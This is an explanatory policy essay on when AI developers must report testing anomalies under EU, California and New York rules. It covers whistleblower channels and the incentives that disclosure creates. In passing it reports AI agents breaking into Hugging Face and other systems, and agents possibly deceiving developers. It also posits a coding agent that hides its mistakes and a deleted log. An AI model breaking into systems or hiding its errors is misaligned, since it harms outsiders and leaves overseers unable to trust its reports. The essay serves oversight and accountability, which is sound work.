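Developers are much more likely to have to report an anomaly in testing once it harms outsiders. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The EU code allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July if the code covered this one. In California, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on whether the agents had deceived it and whether the test was designed to provoke what they did. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, sooner than either deadline. The false tip that Anthropic took nine days to report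 to the Philadelphia police would probably fall outside all three systems because the harm was too small.

Regulators may learn of smaller anomalies in other ways. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In the EU, a company that signs the code sends the AI Office a Model Report before launch, and an honest account of its uncertainty could mention the deleted log. The company does not have to tell customers about the log in either document.

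### When the schedule overrules an employee

A tester who thinks the launch date has cut an investigation short can first record the objection in the anomaly's entry, with the date and the name of whoever made the decision. A manager may still launch, but can't later say that nobody raised the problem. The tester can then take the objection to someone outside the launch team, such as a safety committee or the board.

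SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter. The coding agent's test period lasts four weeks, so the first update could easily arrive after the launch. Reaching senior people may not help either. Before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, who put the release schedule first.

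SB 53 also gives some employees enhanced protection from retaliation when they report AI safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act.

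A complaint about a rushed investigation of one deleted log would probably not meet the first test. It might meet the second if the company had promised in its published framework to allow ten working days for investigating serious anomalies and a manager allowed only three, because large developers can face penalties for not following their own frameworks. If the ten days appear only in an internal test plan, allowing fewer may not break any law. A company that wants its testers protected should therefore put the ten-day rule in its published framework.

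These special protections don't cover leaking to a journalist, and they may not cover contractors or an engineer on another team who saw the emails. Other employment laws may help those people. In New York, the final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential online channel for reports.

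These protections mostly help an employee challenge a dismissal, which can take far longer than a test period, and none of them stops a launch.

A company can make it easier for staff to speak up by giving them permission in advance. When Anthropic asked METR to investigate the break-ins by Claude models, it agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks, with an option to extend. An employee who knew that a deadline had affected a decision could tell METR without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but the permission covered only that investigation.

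### Whether disclosure discourages looking

The main objection to reporting duties is that they punish companies for finding things out. If a company must report a dangerous cause but not an unexplained anomaly, it can avoid the report by not looking for the cause. Public disclosure can have a similar effect, since Cheema could criticise Anthropic's 43% figure only because Anthropic had measured and published it.

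Suppose the coding agent's company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hides its mistakes. An investigation has an 80% chance of settling the question, whichever answer is true. Reporting that the agent hides mistakes would cost the company $100 million in lost sales. If the company only has to report what it establishes, investigating costs it an average of $8 million in lost sales (0.10 × 0.80 × $100 million) plus the cost of the work, while ignoring the anomaly costs nothing.

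Now suppose the company must also publish anomalies that it can't explain, and that publishing this one would cost $20 million in sales. Ignoring the anomaly then costs $20 million. If the company investigates, it expects to lose $12 million, with $8 million from a possible bad finding and $4 million from the 20% chance that the anomaly stays unexplained. An investigation is therefore worth up to $8 million to the company. In this example, the objection is right about a duty to report causes, but a duty to list unexplained anomalies gives the company a reason to investigate them.

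A company could still avoid noticing anomalies by reading fewer transcripts. This is one reason the model entry includes how many runs the testers checked and by what method. A card that lists no anomalies after a review of 200 transcripts should worry a reader more than one that lists three after a review of 40,000.

Companies may also share more if some reports stay confidential. California's SB 53 lets large developers submit their internal-risk summaries confidentially and exempts certain reports from the state's public-records law. Officials can still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep fuller records than they put in their reports and give those records to investigators on request. They point out that voluntary public databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought,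 that could explain an incident.

NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers in the United States. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or accident. An AI regulator could similarly reward early reporting by reducing a company's fine if it reports a problem before a victim or journalist does. The regulator could refuse the reduction if the company knew about the danger and launched anyway.

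A discount on California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly influence a launch, because when each day of delay loses $10 million in sales of the coding agent, the full fine equals less than two and a half hours of sales. The EU could offer a larger discount, since a fine of 3% on a €20 billion turnover is €600 million. However, a confidential report to a regulator would not help a customer with a nearly full disk who is about to install the agent.
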